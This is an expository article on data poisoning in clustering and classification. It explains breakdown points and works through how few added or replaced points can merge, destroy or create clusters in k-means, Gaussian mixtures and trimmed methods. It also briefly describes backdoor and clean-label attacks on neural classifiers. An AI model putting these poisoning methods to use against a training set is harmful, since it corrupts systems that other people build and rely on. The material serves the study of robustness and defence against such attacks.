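# How many poisoned examples it takes to create or destroy a learned category

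## Categories, poisoned examples and the breakdown point

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of the examples from which a machine-learning system learns. An attacker who can place bad examples in a training set does not have to touch the system itself, because the owner's normal training process will then produce a worse result. How much worse depends partly on the number of bad examples. Long before anyone attacked a neural network, statisticians studied how many wrong measurements a summary such as an average can tolerate. Their measure, the breakdown point, is the smallest share of bad points that can drive an estimate to a useless value.

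The same question applies to categories as to averages. A category is a group of inputs that a learner treats alike, either a cluster found in the data or a label that the learner assigns. A poisoned example is a training example that an adversary inserted or altered. Statisticians more often write about outliers, which may be accidental. A faulty instrument can distort an average exactly as a saboteur can, and a theorem about the worst possible set of bad points holds for both.

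### How a learner comes to have categories

Clustering methods look for groups in unlabelled data. In the best-known method, k-means, the analyst chooses the number of clusters, k, and the method searches for k centres that minimise the sum of the squared distances from each data point to its nearest centre. Each point belongs to the cluster of its nearest centre. The usual algorithm starts with k random centres, assigns each point to the nearest one, moves each centre to the mean of its assigned points, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. When k = 1, the centre is the mean of the data, so k-means has the mean's weaknesses.

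A Gaussian mixture model treats the data as drawn from several bell-shaped distributions. In one dimension its density is

f(x) = π₁φ(x; a₁, σ₁) + … + πₖφ(x; aₖ, σₖ),

where φ is the normal density, each aⱼ is the mean of a component, each σⱼ its spread, and the proportions πⱼ sum to 1. The fitting procedure picks the parameters under which the observed data are most probable. As Hennig (2023), in *Some issues in robust clustering*, explains, analysts normally read each component as one cluster and assign a point to the component that most probably produced it. The two methods are close relatives: Hennig (2004), in *Breakdown Points for Maximum Likelihood Estimators of Location-Scale Mixtures*, notes that a mixture whose components all have the same spread corresponds to k-means.

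In either method the analyst can fix k in advance, so that it stays the same when new points arrive, or estimate it from the data. The usual way to estimate k for mixtures is with the Bayesian information criterion, a score that combines goodness of fit with a penalty for every extra parameter.

In classification, the training examples already have labels, and the learner predicts the labels of new inputs. A neural network classifier has two parts. The first, a feature extractor, turns an input such as an image into a list of numbers called features. The second computes a score for each label from those features and picks the label with the highest score. The designer sets the list of labels before training, so poisoned examples cannot add one. They can still change which label an input receives, by altering either the features or the way scores are computed from them, because the network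 learns both from the training data. Ordinary k-means measures distances in coordinates supplied by the analyst, so poisoned examples cannot alter its features.

### The breakdown point

Hampel (1971) introduced the breakdown point to the journals in *A General Qualitative Definition of Robustness*, three years after using it in his doctoral thesis. In *Discussion of "Breakdown and Groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather*, Hampel (2005) credits an earlier idea of J. L. Hodges, the "tolerance of extreme values", as his inspiration. Hampel's definition applies in the limit as the sample size grows. David Donoho and Peter Huber gave the standard version for finite samples in 1983, which lets one count bad points.

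It comes in two forms. Let T(X) be the estimate that a method computes from a sample X of n clean points.

- In the addition form, the adversary adds g points of their choice. Find the smallest g for which they can push the new estimate arbitrarily far from T(X). The breakdown point is g/(n + g).
- In the replacement form, the adversary overwrites g of the n points. Find the smallest g with the same effect. The breakdown point is g/n.

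The numbers 2, 3, 5, 6 and 9 have a mean and median of 5. If an adversary replaces the 9 with 1,000,000, the mean jumps to 200,003.2, while the median stays at 5. A larger false value would move the mean further, without limit. If the adversary instead replaces the 2 and the 3 with huge numbers, the median becomes 9, which is a poor summary but still one of the original measurements. If the adversary replaces a third value with a huge number, the median itself is a false value.

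If the adversary can only add values, four huge ones cannot push the median above 9, because 9 is the fifth of the nine sorted numbers. A fifth huge value can make the median arbitrarily large, because the median of ten numbers is halfway between the fifth and the sixth, and the sixth is now one of the added values.

| Estimate of five numbers | Replacement: bad values needed | Share | Addition: bad values needed | Share |
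|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | 1/5 | 1 | 1/6 |
| Median | 3 | 3/5 | 5 | 1/2 |

For a sample of n points, the median fails after n additions or after (n + 1)/2 replacements, rounded down, and the mean fails after one of either. As the sample grows, the share of bad points needed to make the estimator fail therefore approaches one half for the median and zero for the mean. Serfling (2009) proved in *Inequalities Relating Addition and Replacement Type Finite Sample Breakdown Points* that the addition and replacement breakdown points agree in the limit quite generally, so comparing one estimator's addition figure with another's replacement figure is usually reasonable in large samples. The comparison is less safe in clustering, where Hennig gives numerical examples in which the two are not equivalent. They might differ because someone who can replace points can wipe out a small cluster by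 replacing its members, which someone who can only add points cannot do.

A second source of confusion is that some statisticians, including Loh (2023) in *Robust statistics*, define the breakdown point as the largest share of poisoned examples that an estimate can tolerate. By that definition, the mean has a breakdown point of exactly 0, and the median of five numbers has a breakdown point of 2/5 instead of the 3/5 in the table.

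*Breakdown and Groups* (Davies and Gather, 2005) proves that the breakdown point can't exceed one half for any estimate of location that is translation-equivariant, meaning that adding 10 to all the data raises the estimate by 10. Suppose an adversary moves three of six measurements a distance λ to the right, giving dataset A. Shifting all of A back by λ gives dataset B, in which those three values are back where they began and the other three are λ too far to the left. A and B each differ from the original data in three values, so an estimate that could withstand this much damage would have to stay near its original value on both. But B is A shifted by λ, so the two estimates differ by exactly λ, which the adversary can make as large as they like. No such estimate can withstand the corruption of half the data, because nothing in the data shows which half is good.

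The ceiling disappears without the equivariance condition. For example, an estimate that always returns 0 never breaks down, though it is useless. Davies and Gather knew of no setting without such a symmetry where a class of reasonable estimates had been proved to have a highest breakdown point below 1. This matters for classifiers, which pick from a finite list of labels. Their output cannot go to infinity, so failure must be defined differently.

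The breakdown point depends on the sample as well as the method. Davies and Gather (2007), in *The Breakdown Point*, give a sample of eleven values, five of them equal to 1.3, and estimate its spread by the median distance of the values from their own median. If all eleven values differed, an adversary would have to replace five of them to break this estimate, but in this sample replacing one is enough. Changing the value 1.0 to 1.3 makes six of the eleven identical, so the median distance drops to zero, which statisticians by convention count as breakdown. A filter that looks for extreme values would pass the changed value because it lies among the others.

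### Destroying a category, and creating one

A cluster can be lost by merging with a neighbour, splitting into pieces, or having its points scattered among other clusters. In *Robustness and Outliers*, García-Escudero, Gordaliza and colleagues describe "bridge points", bad points that lie between two groups and can lead a method to join them. These points need not stand out in any single coordinate.

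Counting the poisoned examples needed to destroy a category requires a criterion for when it has been destroyed. One criterion uses the parameters of a mixture model. A component breaks down if its mean or spread goes to infinity or, with the number of components k fixed, if its proportion goes to zero. Researchers using this criterion have differed over whether one broken cluster counts as breakdown or whether every cluster must break. The other criterion uses the membership of the points, and a cluster is dissolved when the new clustering contains no cluster similar enough to it. The two criteria can give different results for the same data.

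A label is destroyed when the classifier predicts its examples as something else. This definition also needs a threshold for how many examples must be misclassified. A network that used to recognise buses but now classifies every bus as a lorry has lost the category under any threshold. If it fails only on yellow school buses, it has lost a subpopulation, which is a group of similar examples in the data, and its overall accuracy may hardly change.

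In clustering, poisoned examples can create a category when a new cluster forms around them. If the number of clusters, k, is fixed, an old cluster is also lost. García-Escudero and colleagues illustrate this with three clear groups and a few scattered outliers. When k was set to three, k-means merged two of the groups and formed the third cluster from outliers alone. In a network with a fixed list of labels, poisoned examples can create a category by changing how the network treats a particular set of inputs. For example, it may give every image with a small sticker in the corner the same label, whatever else the image shows. These images form a new category, even without a new label, because the network treats them alike.

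The data cannot always determine whether a new cluster is false. Hennig knows of no formal definition that separates a group of outliers from a legitimate cluster, and even a cluster of one point may be valid. He points out that a method that resists contamination of up to 20% of the data will also fail to take proper account of a real, distant cluster that makes up 10%. Methods with a high breakdown point can therefore neglect small but real categories.

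### What an adversary can do, and to what end

An adversary may be able to insert, remove or alter examples. *Analysis of Label-Flip Poisoning Attack on Machine Learning Based Malware Detector* (2023) separates the ability to inject new data from the ability to modify existing data, including its labels. Some attacks change only the labels. Others, which *Assessing Vulnerabilities of Adversarial Learning Algorithm through Poisoning Attacks* (2023) describes as clean-label attacks, change the inputs, sometimes by amounts too small for a person to notice. These attacks leave every label correct, so a person checking the labels would not catch them.

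Attack size is the number of training examples an attacker inserts plus the number they remove. Changing an example's label counts as two, because it is equivalent to removing the example and inserting a copy with a different label. A guarantee that holds up to attack size ten therefore covers up to ten insertions or five changed labels.

The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) sorts attacks by intent. Indiscriminate poisoning, which NIST, the US standards institute, calls availability poisoning, lowers overall accuracy. Targeted poisoning changes the predictions on chosen inputs without affecting general performance. A backdoor is behaviour that the model learns from poisoned examples and shows only when the input contains a trigger, such as a sticker.

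Indiscriminate poisoning is closest to the classical breakdown point, since the adversary wants to ruin the whole estimate. Destroying one label is a targeted attack on an entire category. A backdoor creates a category and ideally leaves the existing ones intact, so accuracy on clean inputs is a poor test for it. There is no reason to expect these attacks to need the same number of poisoned examples, and a figure for one is not evidence about another.

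### Bounds, certificates and attacks that worked

Once the learner, the clean data, the adversary's options and the definition of failure are fixed, there is a smallest number of poisoned examples, m, that can cause the failure, provided poisoning can cause it at all. We can calculate m exactly for a median, but nobody can at present for a large neural network, where published numbers are upper or lower bounds on m.

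An upper bound is a proof that m is at most some number, and one successful attack is enough to prove it. In the sample of five, three huge replacements break the median, so m ≤ 3. A lower bound is a proof that m is at least some number, which is harder because it must rule out every possible attack. The proof is still easy for the median. After any two replacements, three of the five values are original, so the median must lie within the range of the original data. Therefore m ≥ 3, and the two bounds together give m = 3. When a theorem gives such a bound for a whole class of learners or data sets, it is a worst-case bound, meaning that the adversary knows everything and makes the best possible choice, so a careless attacker may need far more poisoned examples.

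A certificate is a proof that a given prediction cannot change under any attack up to a stated size, so it gives a lower bound on m for that prediction. If a certificate covers nine insertions, m is at least ten. Ten insertions might still not be enough, because the true value could be a thousand and the proof method too weak to show it.

An attack that worked in an experiment gives an upper bound on m. If 100 poisoned examples changed a prediction, m is at most 100 for that network, trained in that way on that data, though a better attack might have needed only three. A failed attack establishes much less, because the attacker may have chosen the wrong examples. Overwriting three of the five numbers with 10s moves the median only to 10, but overwriting the same three with larger numbers can move it arbitrarily far.

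Observed counts also generalize poorly from one set-up to another. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) cites a shared benchmark for backdoor and targeted attacks, on which the same kinds of attack performed very differently depending on the training protocol, network architecture and data set. A count is therefore known to hold only for the set-up it came from until someone reproduces it elsewhere.

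## With a fixed number of clusters, one distant point can destroy a cluster

When the analyst fixes the number of clusters, k, in advance, one added point can make k-means or an ordinary Gaussian mixture lose a cluster, however many clean points there are. If the point is far enough away, it forms one of the k clusters by itself, leaving only k − 1 for the original data.

### Why a distant point gets its own cluster

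Take six points on a line, 0, 1, 2, 10, 11 and 12, with k = 2. The k-means centres are 1 and 11, and the squared distances add up to 4. Now an adversary adds a seventh point at y, somewhere to the right. Two clusterings compete for the lowest cost:

- The new point joins the right-hand group. The total cost is 4 + ¾(y − 11)².
- The new point has a cluster to itself and costs nothing. The six original points share a centre at 6, which costs 154.

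The first sum of squared distances grows without limit as y moves away, while the second does not depend on y. They are equal when y is about 25.1. A point at 20 moves the right-hand centre from 11 to 13.25, but a point at 26 merges the two original groups. The second centre then sits exactly on the adversary's point, so the adversary can move it as far as they like. Breakdown therefore occurs at a share of 1/(n + 1), the smallest possible.

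With more clusters, the adversary has little control over which ones merge. Once the outlier has its own centre, k-means places the remaining k − 1 centres to minimise the total squared distance to the original data, which usually merges two clusters that are small or close together. The outlier's direction doesn't affect which clusters merge.

With plain distances instead of squared ones, as in k-medians, a single point can still destroy a cluster, but it has to be farther away. In the six-point example, the total distance is y − 7 if the new point stays with the right-hand group and 30 if the two groups merge, so they merge once y exceeds 37, rather than 25.1 with squared distances. García-Escudero and colleagues describe the same pattern for Partitioning Around Medoids (PAM), a relative of k-medians whose centres must be data points. PAM withstands a moderate outlier more often than k-means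 does, but a single very remote one still breaks it.

This is surprising because plain distances make the median robust. García-Escudero and Gordaliza (1999), in *Robustness properties of k means and trimmed k means*, studied a family of such penalties and found that the protection they give a single centre does not carry over to several. A penalty that grows slowly limits how hard one point can pull on a centre, but it doesn't limit how much the total penalty falls when that point gets a centre of its own. With k = 1, this can't happen because there is no spare centre. According to García-Escudero and colleagues, k-means and PAM have a breakdown point of zero for every data set, even when the groups are clearly separated.

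A penalty that stops growing beyond some distance is slightly more robust. Georgogiannis shows in *Robust k-means* that, with such a penalty, replacing one point cannot move any centre arbitrarily far, but replacing two points can for some data sets.

Hennig doubts that the merger should always be called a breakdown, since a distant point may be a legitimate cluster. If two of the original clusters lay close together, one Gaussian may fit their union nearly as well as two did. This doubt seems right for data that k − 1 clusters describe almost as well as k. It is harder to accept in the six-point example, where the merger raises the original points' sum of squared distances to their cluster means from 4 to 154.

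### Hennig's theorem for mixtures

In a mixture model, each point has k membership weights, one for each component, that sum to 1, so an added point at y has a weight of at least 1/k in some component. The mean of a Gaussian component is the weighted average of all the points. The total weight in that component is at most n + 1, so the added point contributes at least y/(k(n + 1)) to its mean. The contribution of the clean points stays bounded, so the mean goes to infinity with y.

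Hennig sets a minimum spread, σ₀, for the model's components. Without it, the fitting procedure could centre a component on a single data point and shrink its spread towards zero, and the likelihood would grow without limit. He shows that limiting the ratio between the spreads instead, which includes the k-means-like case of equal spreads, gives no better protection against a distant point.

His Theorem 4.4, from 2004, covers several broken components at once. For any r smaller than k, and for any clean data set, r added points can break r components, so the breakdown point for r components is at most

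r/(n + r).

The theorem holds for every component shape that is symmetric, continuous, positive everywhere and decreasing away from its centre. These shapes include both the normal distribution and the heavier-tailed distributions that statisticians have proposed as a remedy.

The proof places the first added point a distance m to the right of the largest clean value, the second at 2m, and so on up to rm. As m grows, the clean points stay together while the r added points move infinitely far from them and from each other, which leaves r + 1 groups. If the fitted mixture had no component near one of these groups, the density at that group's points would shrink to zero and their log-likelihood would go to minus infinity. The other points could not offset this, because the minimum spread of σ₀ puts an upper bound on the density everywhere.

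Because k is at least r + 1, a mixture can instead have one component on each group, and its log-likelihood then stays above a fixed number however large m becomes. The fitting procedure maximizes the likelihood, so for large m every group must have a component near it. As m grows, r components therefore follow the added points to infinity, and at most k − r remain for the clean data.

For 1,000 clean points in ten clusters, adding nine points, or 0.9% of the enlarged data set, is enough to leave all the clean data in a single cluster. With a million clean points, nine are still enough, though they may have to lie farther out, and they make up less than 0.001% of the enlarged data set. The theorem gives only an upper bound because fewer points might sometimes be enough, by driving the proportion of some component to zero. For r = 1 the bound is exact, since at least one point must be added.

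Hennig advises against setting k above the expected number of clusters to leave spare ones for outliers. Two spare clusters may absorb two distant points, but an adversary can add a third, and if there are no outliers, the spare clusters will split real groups. Estimating k from the data avoids this dilemma.

New work still starts from the one-outlier result. In *Outlier-Robust Multi-Group Gaussian Mixture Modeling with Flexible Group Reassignment*, Puchhammer, Wilms and Filzmoser (2025) cite it as their reason for analysing the breakdown of their own method on idealised, well-clustered data.

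### Heavy tails change how far, not how many

Hennig built a data set of 50 values, 25 spaced like a normal sample around 0 and 25 around 5, both with a spread of 1. He compared four models with k = 2 and σ₀ = 0.025, and all four recovered the two groups almost exactly on the clean data. He then added one point and determined how large it had to be before the 50 clean values fell into one cluster and the second component fit only the outlier.

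| Model | Position of the added point at breakdown |
|---|---|
| Normal mixture | about 15.2 |
| t mixture, ν = 3 | about 800 |
| t mixture, ν = 1 | about 3.8 million |
| Normal mixture with estimated noise component | about 35 million |

A t distribution resembles the normal but has heavier tails, so it assigns higher probability density to distant values. Its tails get heavier as ν, the degrees of freedom, gets smaller. The noise component in the last row is an extra component with constant density over the whole range of the data, meant to collect points that belong to no cluster.

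The positions differ so much because the models penalise distance differently. Under a normal component with a given spread, the log-density of a point falls with the square of its distance from the mean. The component can widen to accommodate the point, but then it fits its own 25 values badly. Under a t component, the log-density falls only with the logarithm of the distance, roughly as (ν + 1) log y. The noise component has a density of one over the range of the data, and the outlier stretches that range, so the log-density there falls as log y. Because a logarithm grows slowly, the outlier must be in the millions before merging the two clean groups becomes the better fit. But the logarithm has no upper limit, whereas the loss from merging the groups is fixed, so one point is still enough in all four models.

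The exact positions depend on the minimum spread, σ₀. With a smaller σ₀, a one-point component has a higher peak and adds more to the likelihood, so the break happens at a shorter distance.

The difference in the table is useful against accidental errors. The value 15.2 is only about ten spreads from the nearer group. A slipped decimal point that turns 5.0 into 50 would exceed it, but would leave either t mixture intact. Heavy tails give no protection against an adversary who can write any number into the data.

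Filtering the data first can fail in a similar way. Hennig added an outlier at 50 to the same 50 values and applied a procedure that removes "clutter", meaning points unusually far from their nearest neighbours. It removed the outlier. When he added a second outlier at 10¹⁰⁰, the procedure no longer classified the one at 50 as clutter, because its distance from its nearest neighbours was tiny compared with that of the new outlier.

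Heavy tails do change the count when the adversary wants to break all k components at once. With k distant points, k − 1 components can follow outliers, but as long as clean points are in the majority, at least one component must still give most of its weight to them. In a normal mixture that component's mean is an ordinary weighted average, so whatever weight it gives to outliers pulls it to infinity too, and k points break all k components. A single t distribution, by contrast, withstands any share of bad points below 1/(ν + 1). Hennig concludes that the breakdown point of a t mixture for all k components is at least

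1/(ν + 1),

which is one half for ν = 1 and one quarter for ν = 3. With 1,000 clean points and ten clusters, ten additions can break every component of a normal mixture, while a t mixture with ν = 3 requires at least 334. But this protects only the last component. Nine additions still break the other nine.

Even the normal mixture's total collapse depends partly on how collapse is defined. The last component's mean goes to infinity, but the component usually still contains all the clean points. If we judge clusters by their membership, an original cluster that held more than half of the clean data has survived.

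### When distances have a limit

Ackerman, Ben-David and colleagues (2013) appear to contradict all this in *Clustering Oligarchies*. They call a small set of points an oligarchy if it radically changes how a method clusters the rest. They prove that k-means, k-medians and k-medoids resist small added sets when the original data are well clustered, and that several other standard methods do not. Their analysis also uses a fixed number of clusters.

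They measure damage by δ, the share of pairs of original points that are together in one clustering and apart in the other. Let Y be the original data and O the added set, with |Y| and |O| points. The original data have k clusters, each with a diameter of at most s and containing at most a share β of the points. Any distance between points in different clusters is more than α times any distance within a cluster. For k-means they prove

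δ ≤ (8/α²) · (1 + 4|O|/(|Y|s²)) + 2kβ².

The result depends on the added points only through the ratio |O|/|Y|, so a single added point matters less as the data set grows. In Hennig's theorem, one point is enough to destroy a cluster however large the data set is.

The results differ because Ackerman and colleagues require that no two points, including the added ones, are more than a distance of 1 apart. They attribute the difference from earlier results to this limit. Without it, they write, a single outlier can force original clusters to merge in all the standard methods they study.

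A small calculation connects the two results. Take two tight clusters of m points each, with their centres a distance d apart, and let an adversary place g points together at a distance Rd beyond the nearer cluster. If these points join that cluster, the k-means cost rises by R²d² · mg/(m + g). If they take a centre for themselves and the original clusters merge, it rises by d² · m/2. The merger is cheaper when

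g > m/(2R² − 1).

For the six-point example, with m = 3 and g = 1, this again gives a threshold of 25.1. For two clusters of 1,000 points, it gives the following numbers.

| Distance of the added points (R, in multiples of the gap between clusters) | Added points needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,001 |
| 2 | 143 |
| 5 | 21 |
| 10 | 6 |
| 23 | 1 |

If R is fixed, the number of poisoned points needed to destroy a cluster grows in proportion to the size of the clusters, but if R is unlimited, one point is always enough. An adversary can use fewer points by placing them farther away, so k-means is fragile in Hennig's setting, which doesn't limit distance, and robust in the other, which does.

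The guarantee of Ackerman and colleagues is also too weak to rule out the loss of one category, though it can rule out a wholesale rearrangement of the data. The largest cluster holds at least a share 1/k of the data, so the last term of their bound, 2kβ², is never below 2/k. With two clusters, the bound is therefore at least 1, which δ cannot exceed anyway. With ten equal clusters, the last term is 0.2, but merging two of them changes only about 2% of the pairs.

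Their analysis of the usual k-means algorithm gives a sharper result. The algorithm returns the original clusters exactly if they are well separated, the smallest is large enough relative to the added set, and the algorithm starts with one centre in each original cluster. Random starting centres rarely meet the last condition, so the analyst would have to run the algorithm many times and keep the result with the lowest k-means objective. For ten equal clusters, their formula gives roughly 81,000 runs for a 95% probability of at least one good start. Even then, the result with the lowest objective need not come from a run with a good start, so the final guarantee is again a bound on pairs.

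Other methods fail even with the limit on distances. Linkage methods start with every point as its own cluster and repeatedly merge the two closest clusters until k remain. Ackerman and colleagues prove that k − 1 added points can overturn the results of the single, average and complete versions, which differ in how they measure the distance between clusters. The same holds for methods that minimise the largest cluster diameter or radius, and for the usual k-means algorithm when its starting centres are points chosen to be far apart.

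Each of these methods always finds a clustering into k well-separated groups if one exists, and the adversary can exploit this. If the original data occupy a small enough part of the space, the adversary can place k − 1 points far from the data and from one another. The best-separated clustering then gives each added point its own cluster and puts all the original data in the remaining one, however distinct the original groups were. The number of clean points doesn't matter, because these methods compare distances between groups without counting how many points a merger would affect, whereas in k-means every clean point adds to the objective.

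Users sometimes want this sensitivity. Ackerman and colleagues give the example of placing fire stations to minimize the longest distance from any household to its nearest station. A few remote houses should then strongly affect the result.

Rejecting implausible values protects k-means more than readers might expect from the tables, because the adversary must then supply a fraction of the data instead of one point. Average linkage with k = 2 needs a much tighter check, because one added point can merge two groups as soon as its distance from every clean point exceeds the largest distance between any two clean points.

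## Trimming and fixed noise levels raise the bound, but only for well-separated clusters

A single distant point can destroy a cluster because a method with fixed k has to fit that point somewhere. Two remedies let the method leave such points out. Trimming discards a set number of the worst-fitting points. A fixed noise level gives every point a minimum density, however distant, so giving a single outlier its own cluster improves the fit only a little. Either remedy can raise the number of poisoned examples needed from one to a sizeable fraction of a cluster, but only if the clean clusters are large enough and far enough apart.

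### Fit, rank, drop, refit

In trimmed k-means, the analyst chooses the number of clusters, k, and the number of points to drop, q. The method minimises the sum of squared distances from the n − q retained points to their nearest centres, over both the positions of the k centres and the choice of points to retain. The usual algorithm adds one step to each round of ordinary k-means: before moving the centres, it drops the q points farthest from their nearest centre, then computes the new means from the rest. A point dropped in one round can return in the next. The sum of squares never rises, so the algorithm always stops, but it may stop at a poor solution. In the earlier example with points at 0, 1, 2, 10, 11 and 12, suppose there is also an outlier at 1,000, with k = 2 and q = 1. From starting centres at 1 and 11, the algorithm drops the outlier and finishes with a sum of squares of 4. From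 starting centres at 1 and 1,000, the outlier's distance to its nearest centre is zero, so the algorithm drops 12 instead and stops at 110.8, with the outlier still in a cluster of its own. Analysts therefore run the algorithm from many starting points and keep the result with the smallest sum of squares.

Like k-means, trimmed k-means is biased towards round clusters of similar spread. Gallegos and Ritter (2005), in *A Robust Method for Cluster Analysis*, relax this by minimising the determinant of the pooled scatter matrix W, which adds up the squared deviations and cross-products of the retained points around their own cluster means. The clusters may then be elongated, as long as they all have the same shape. The algorithm is the same except that it measures distances relative to W, and Gallegos and Ritter prove that no round can increase the determinant.

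TCLUST, which García-Escudero and colleagues introduced in 2008, lets each cluster have its own shape and size. It limits the ratio of the largest variance to the smallest, across all clusters and directions, to stop any cluster from shrinking onto a few points.

### A bound for every data set and a bound for separated data

Trimming q points cannot protect against more than q replacements. If an adversary replaces q + 1 points, the method must keep at least one of them, and the adversary can place it arbitrarily far away. The breakdown point is therefore at most (q + 1)/n for any data set of n points.

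The guarantee that holds for every data set is much weaker. Gallegos and Ritter prove that their method always survives one replacement if it trims at least one point, retains enough others, and breaks ties by choosing the solution whose cluster means are closest together. But on some data sets, two replacements can make it break down, however many points it trims. Their example for k = 2 has one compact group and q isolated strays. The adversary moves two points from the compact group to a distant spot, side by side. Because the pair is so tight, the method keeps it as the second cluster and uses its whole trimming allowance on the strays. The breakdown point for the class of all data sets is therefore 2/n, which goes to zero as the data set grows.

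Gallegos and Ritter use ten points on a line to show the effect of separation. The left group is −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 and the right group is a + 2, a + 3, a + 4, a + 5, a + 6, so the gap between them is a. The method looks for two clusters and drops two points. In one dimension the determinant is the sum of squares, so the example also applies to trimmed k-means.

The adversary replaces a + 3 and a + 4 with two nearly identical values far away. Two solutions compete:

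- The method drops the two false values. The left group stays whole at a cost of 10, and the remaining right-hand points, a + 2, a + 5 and a + 6, cost 26/3. The total is about 18.7.
- The method keeps the false pair as a cluster, at almost no cost, and drops a + 5 and a + 6. The point a + 2 has to join the left group. The total is 10 + (5/6)(a + 2)².

The second solution has the lower objective value when (a + 2)² < 10.4, or when a is below about 1.225. The right-hand group then disappears, because one of its points joins the left group and the method discards two as outliers. Above 1.225, the method tolerates any two replacements instead of only one, so the adversary needs three. The tolerance cannot rise further while the method drops only two points.

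The general theorem applies to data sets whose groups are sufficiently separated. For any part of one group and any part of another, the squared distance between their means, measured relative to the scatter within groups, must exceed twice the ratio of the largest scatter determinant to the smallest one found among sufficiently large parts of a group. Moving the groups apart increases the distance but leaves the ratio unchanged, so any set of groups meets this condition once the gaps are wide enough. The theorem is conservative, and in the ten-point example it guarantees protection against two replacements only for a > 20.

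For data with this property, the breakdown point equals the ceiling, (q + 1)/n, if every group also contains more than 2q points and n − 2q exceeds k(k − 1)d, where d is the number of coordinates.

The first condition limits the guarantee to about half as many replacements as there are points in the smallest cluster. With 1,000 points in ten equal clusters, q can be at most 49, so the adversary needs 50 replacements, or 5% of the data. With k equal clusters, the adversary needs to replace about 1/(2k) of the data, so the guarantee weakens as the number of categories grows.

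The second condition limits the dimension d. With ten clusters and q = 49, it requires 902 > 90d, which allows at most ten coordinates. With twelve or more coordinates, no choice of q satisfies it for 1,000 points. The method may still work in those cases, but the theorem no longer guarantees any protection.

A robust summary of the whole clustering can remain stable even when individual clusters are lost. Gallegos and Ritter prove that, if the method retains enough points, an adversary must replace q + k points to ruin the pooled scatter matrix, whether or not the data are well separated. Even without trimming, the adversary must replace k points, because k − 1 distant points can each form their own cluster without adding any scatter. In the ten-cluster example, an analyst who monitored only the pooled scatter could lose nine clusters before it went to infinity.

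### A noise level fixed in advance

An outlier can dilute the usual noise component of a mixture model by stretching the range of the data. Hennig therefore proposes to fix the noise density in advance at a constant, b, over the whole line. The result is not a proper probability distribution, since a constant over an infinite line has an infinite total, but the fitting procedure still works. It maximises

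Σᵢ log( f(xᵢ) + π₀b ),

where f(x) is the combined density of the k clusters, weighted by their proportions, and π₀ is the proportion of noise. Each point contributes at least log(π₀b), wherever it lies. An outlier at 10¹⁰⁰ does no more harm than one at 500.

Hennig's Theorem 4.11 gives a condition under which g added points cannot break any cluster. Let Lⱼ be the best log-likelihood that the clean data can reach with j clusters plus noise, and let f_max be the highest density that a component can have, which it reaches at its centre when its spread equals the minimum σ₀. The k clusters are safe from g additions if, for every j < k,

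Lⱼ < Σᵢ log( f(xᵢ) + (π₀ + g/n)b ) + g log( (π₀ + g/n)b ) + (n + g) log( n/(n + g) ) − g log f_max.

The first three terms on the right are the log-likelihood of all the data if the clusters stay where they are and the added points become noise. The last term subtracts the most that the added points could contribute if clusters formed on them. The clusters are therefore safe as long as no solution with fewer clusters fits the clean data nearly as well. The required difference in fit depends on g.

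Hennig tested this on the same 50 values, with σ₀ at 0.025 and b = 0.0117. With the groups centred at 0 and 5, the best one-cluster solution has a log-likelihood of −119.7. This is below the right-hand side for one added point (−111.7) but not for two (−122.4), so the theorem guarantees safety against only one. Two outliers at 50 did no damage, but with three the second component moved to the outliers. With the groups at 0 and 50, the theorem gives a breakdown point of at least 8/58 (eight added points), and Hennig needed 11 outliers to break the fit.

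A simpler calculation reproduces both of his observed counts. Suppose that the adversary puts g identical points far from everything else. Each of them contributes log b as noise or log f_max as a cluster, apart from a weight that is the same in both cases. The method therefore gives up a clean cluster when

g · log(f_max/b) > L_k − L_{k−1}.

With Hennig's settings, log(f_max/b) is about 7.2.

| Centres of the two groups | Loss from giving up one cluster | Outliers needed by this rule | Needed according to Theorem 4.11 | Needed in Hennig's trials |
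|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 5 | about 20 | 3 | at least 2 | 3 |
| 0 and 50 | about 79 | 11 | at least 8 | 11 |

The theorem's figures are lower because it has to cover every possible placement of the added points, and its proof is not tight.

Under the rule, separation helps only up to a point. When the groups are close, merging them carries the smallest penalty of any way to give up a cluster, but that penalty grows with the distance between them. At a distance of 50, treating one of the groups as noise already carries a smaller penalty, about 3.1 per point, or 79 for 25 points. This penalty does not depend on distance, so moving the second group from 50 to 5,000 would leave the count at 11.

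If the constant b is too high, the method can easily treat a genuine cluster as noise. If it is too low, the penalty for leaving outliers as noise is large, so fewer of them are enough to form a cluster. By the same rule, b = 10⁻⁸ would reduce the count for the groups at 0 and 50 from 11 to 7. As b approaches zero, the method becomes an ordinary Gaussian mixture, which one point can break.

Coretto and Hennig (2017), in *Consistency, Breakdown Robustness, and Algorithms for Robust Improper Maximum Likelihood Clustering*, extend the method to several dimensions and call it RIMLE. They write the constant density as δ and limit the ratio of variances as TCLUST does. They also cap the proportion of noise, normally at one half, because the method could otherwise classify almost every point as noise and fit the few that remain arbitrarily well. Their breakdown theorem keeps Hennig's condition and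 also requires that the noise already in the data and the added points together stay below the cap.

### Why no method can protect a small cluster

Suppose a data set has k clusters, one of which contains m points. An adversary copies those m points and places the copies far away on the other side of the data. There are now k + 1 groups, and a method with fixed k has to merge two of them or leave one out. Nothing in the data shows which of the two identical groups is the original, so no method that relies on the data alone can guarantee that it keeps the original.

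An adversary who is allowed to replace points can overwrite the smallest cluster, so the replacement breakdown point cannot exceed that cluster's share of the data, as Hennig notes.

The adversary needs fewer than m points against the fixed noise level, because they can pack their points more tightly than the genuine ones. With Hennig's settings, treating a distant cluster as noise lowers the log-likelihood by 3.1 per point, and each packed outlier raises it by 7.2, so the adversary needs about 0.44m points. For a cluster of 25 points this is 11, whether the other clusters contain 25 points or 50,000. So the share of the whole data set needed for breakdown can be tiny even when every cluster is perfectly separated.

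Trimming can also remove a small cluster when there is no adversary. Take the ten points 0 to 9 and a distant pair at 100 and 101, with k = 2 and q = 2. If the method keeps the pair as a cluster and drops two points from the large group, the smallest possible sum of squared distances to the cluster means is 42.5. If it drops the pair and splits the large group into 0–4 and 5–9, the sum is 20, so it discards a genuine category and divides another in two. Hennig gives a similar example for a noise component, with 45 points around 0 and five around 5. When he let the Bayesian information criterion choose the number of clusters, the best fit had one cluster and treated the other five points as noise.

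Coretto and Hennig conclude that any useful breakdown bound for clustering with fixed k has to assume something about the data, usually that the clusters are homogeneous and strongly separated.

### Choosing how much to leave out

The theorems assume that the analyst fixes q or δ before seeing the data. In practice, analysts often choose them by looking at the data, which an adversary may have altered.

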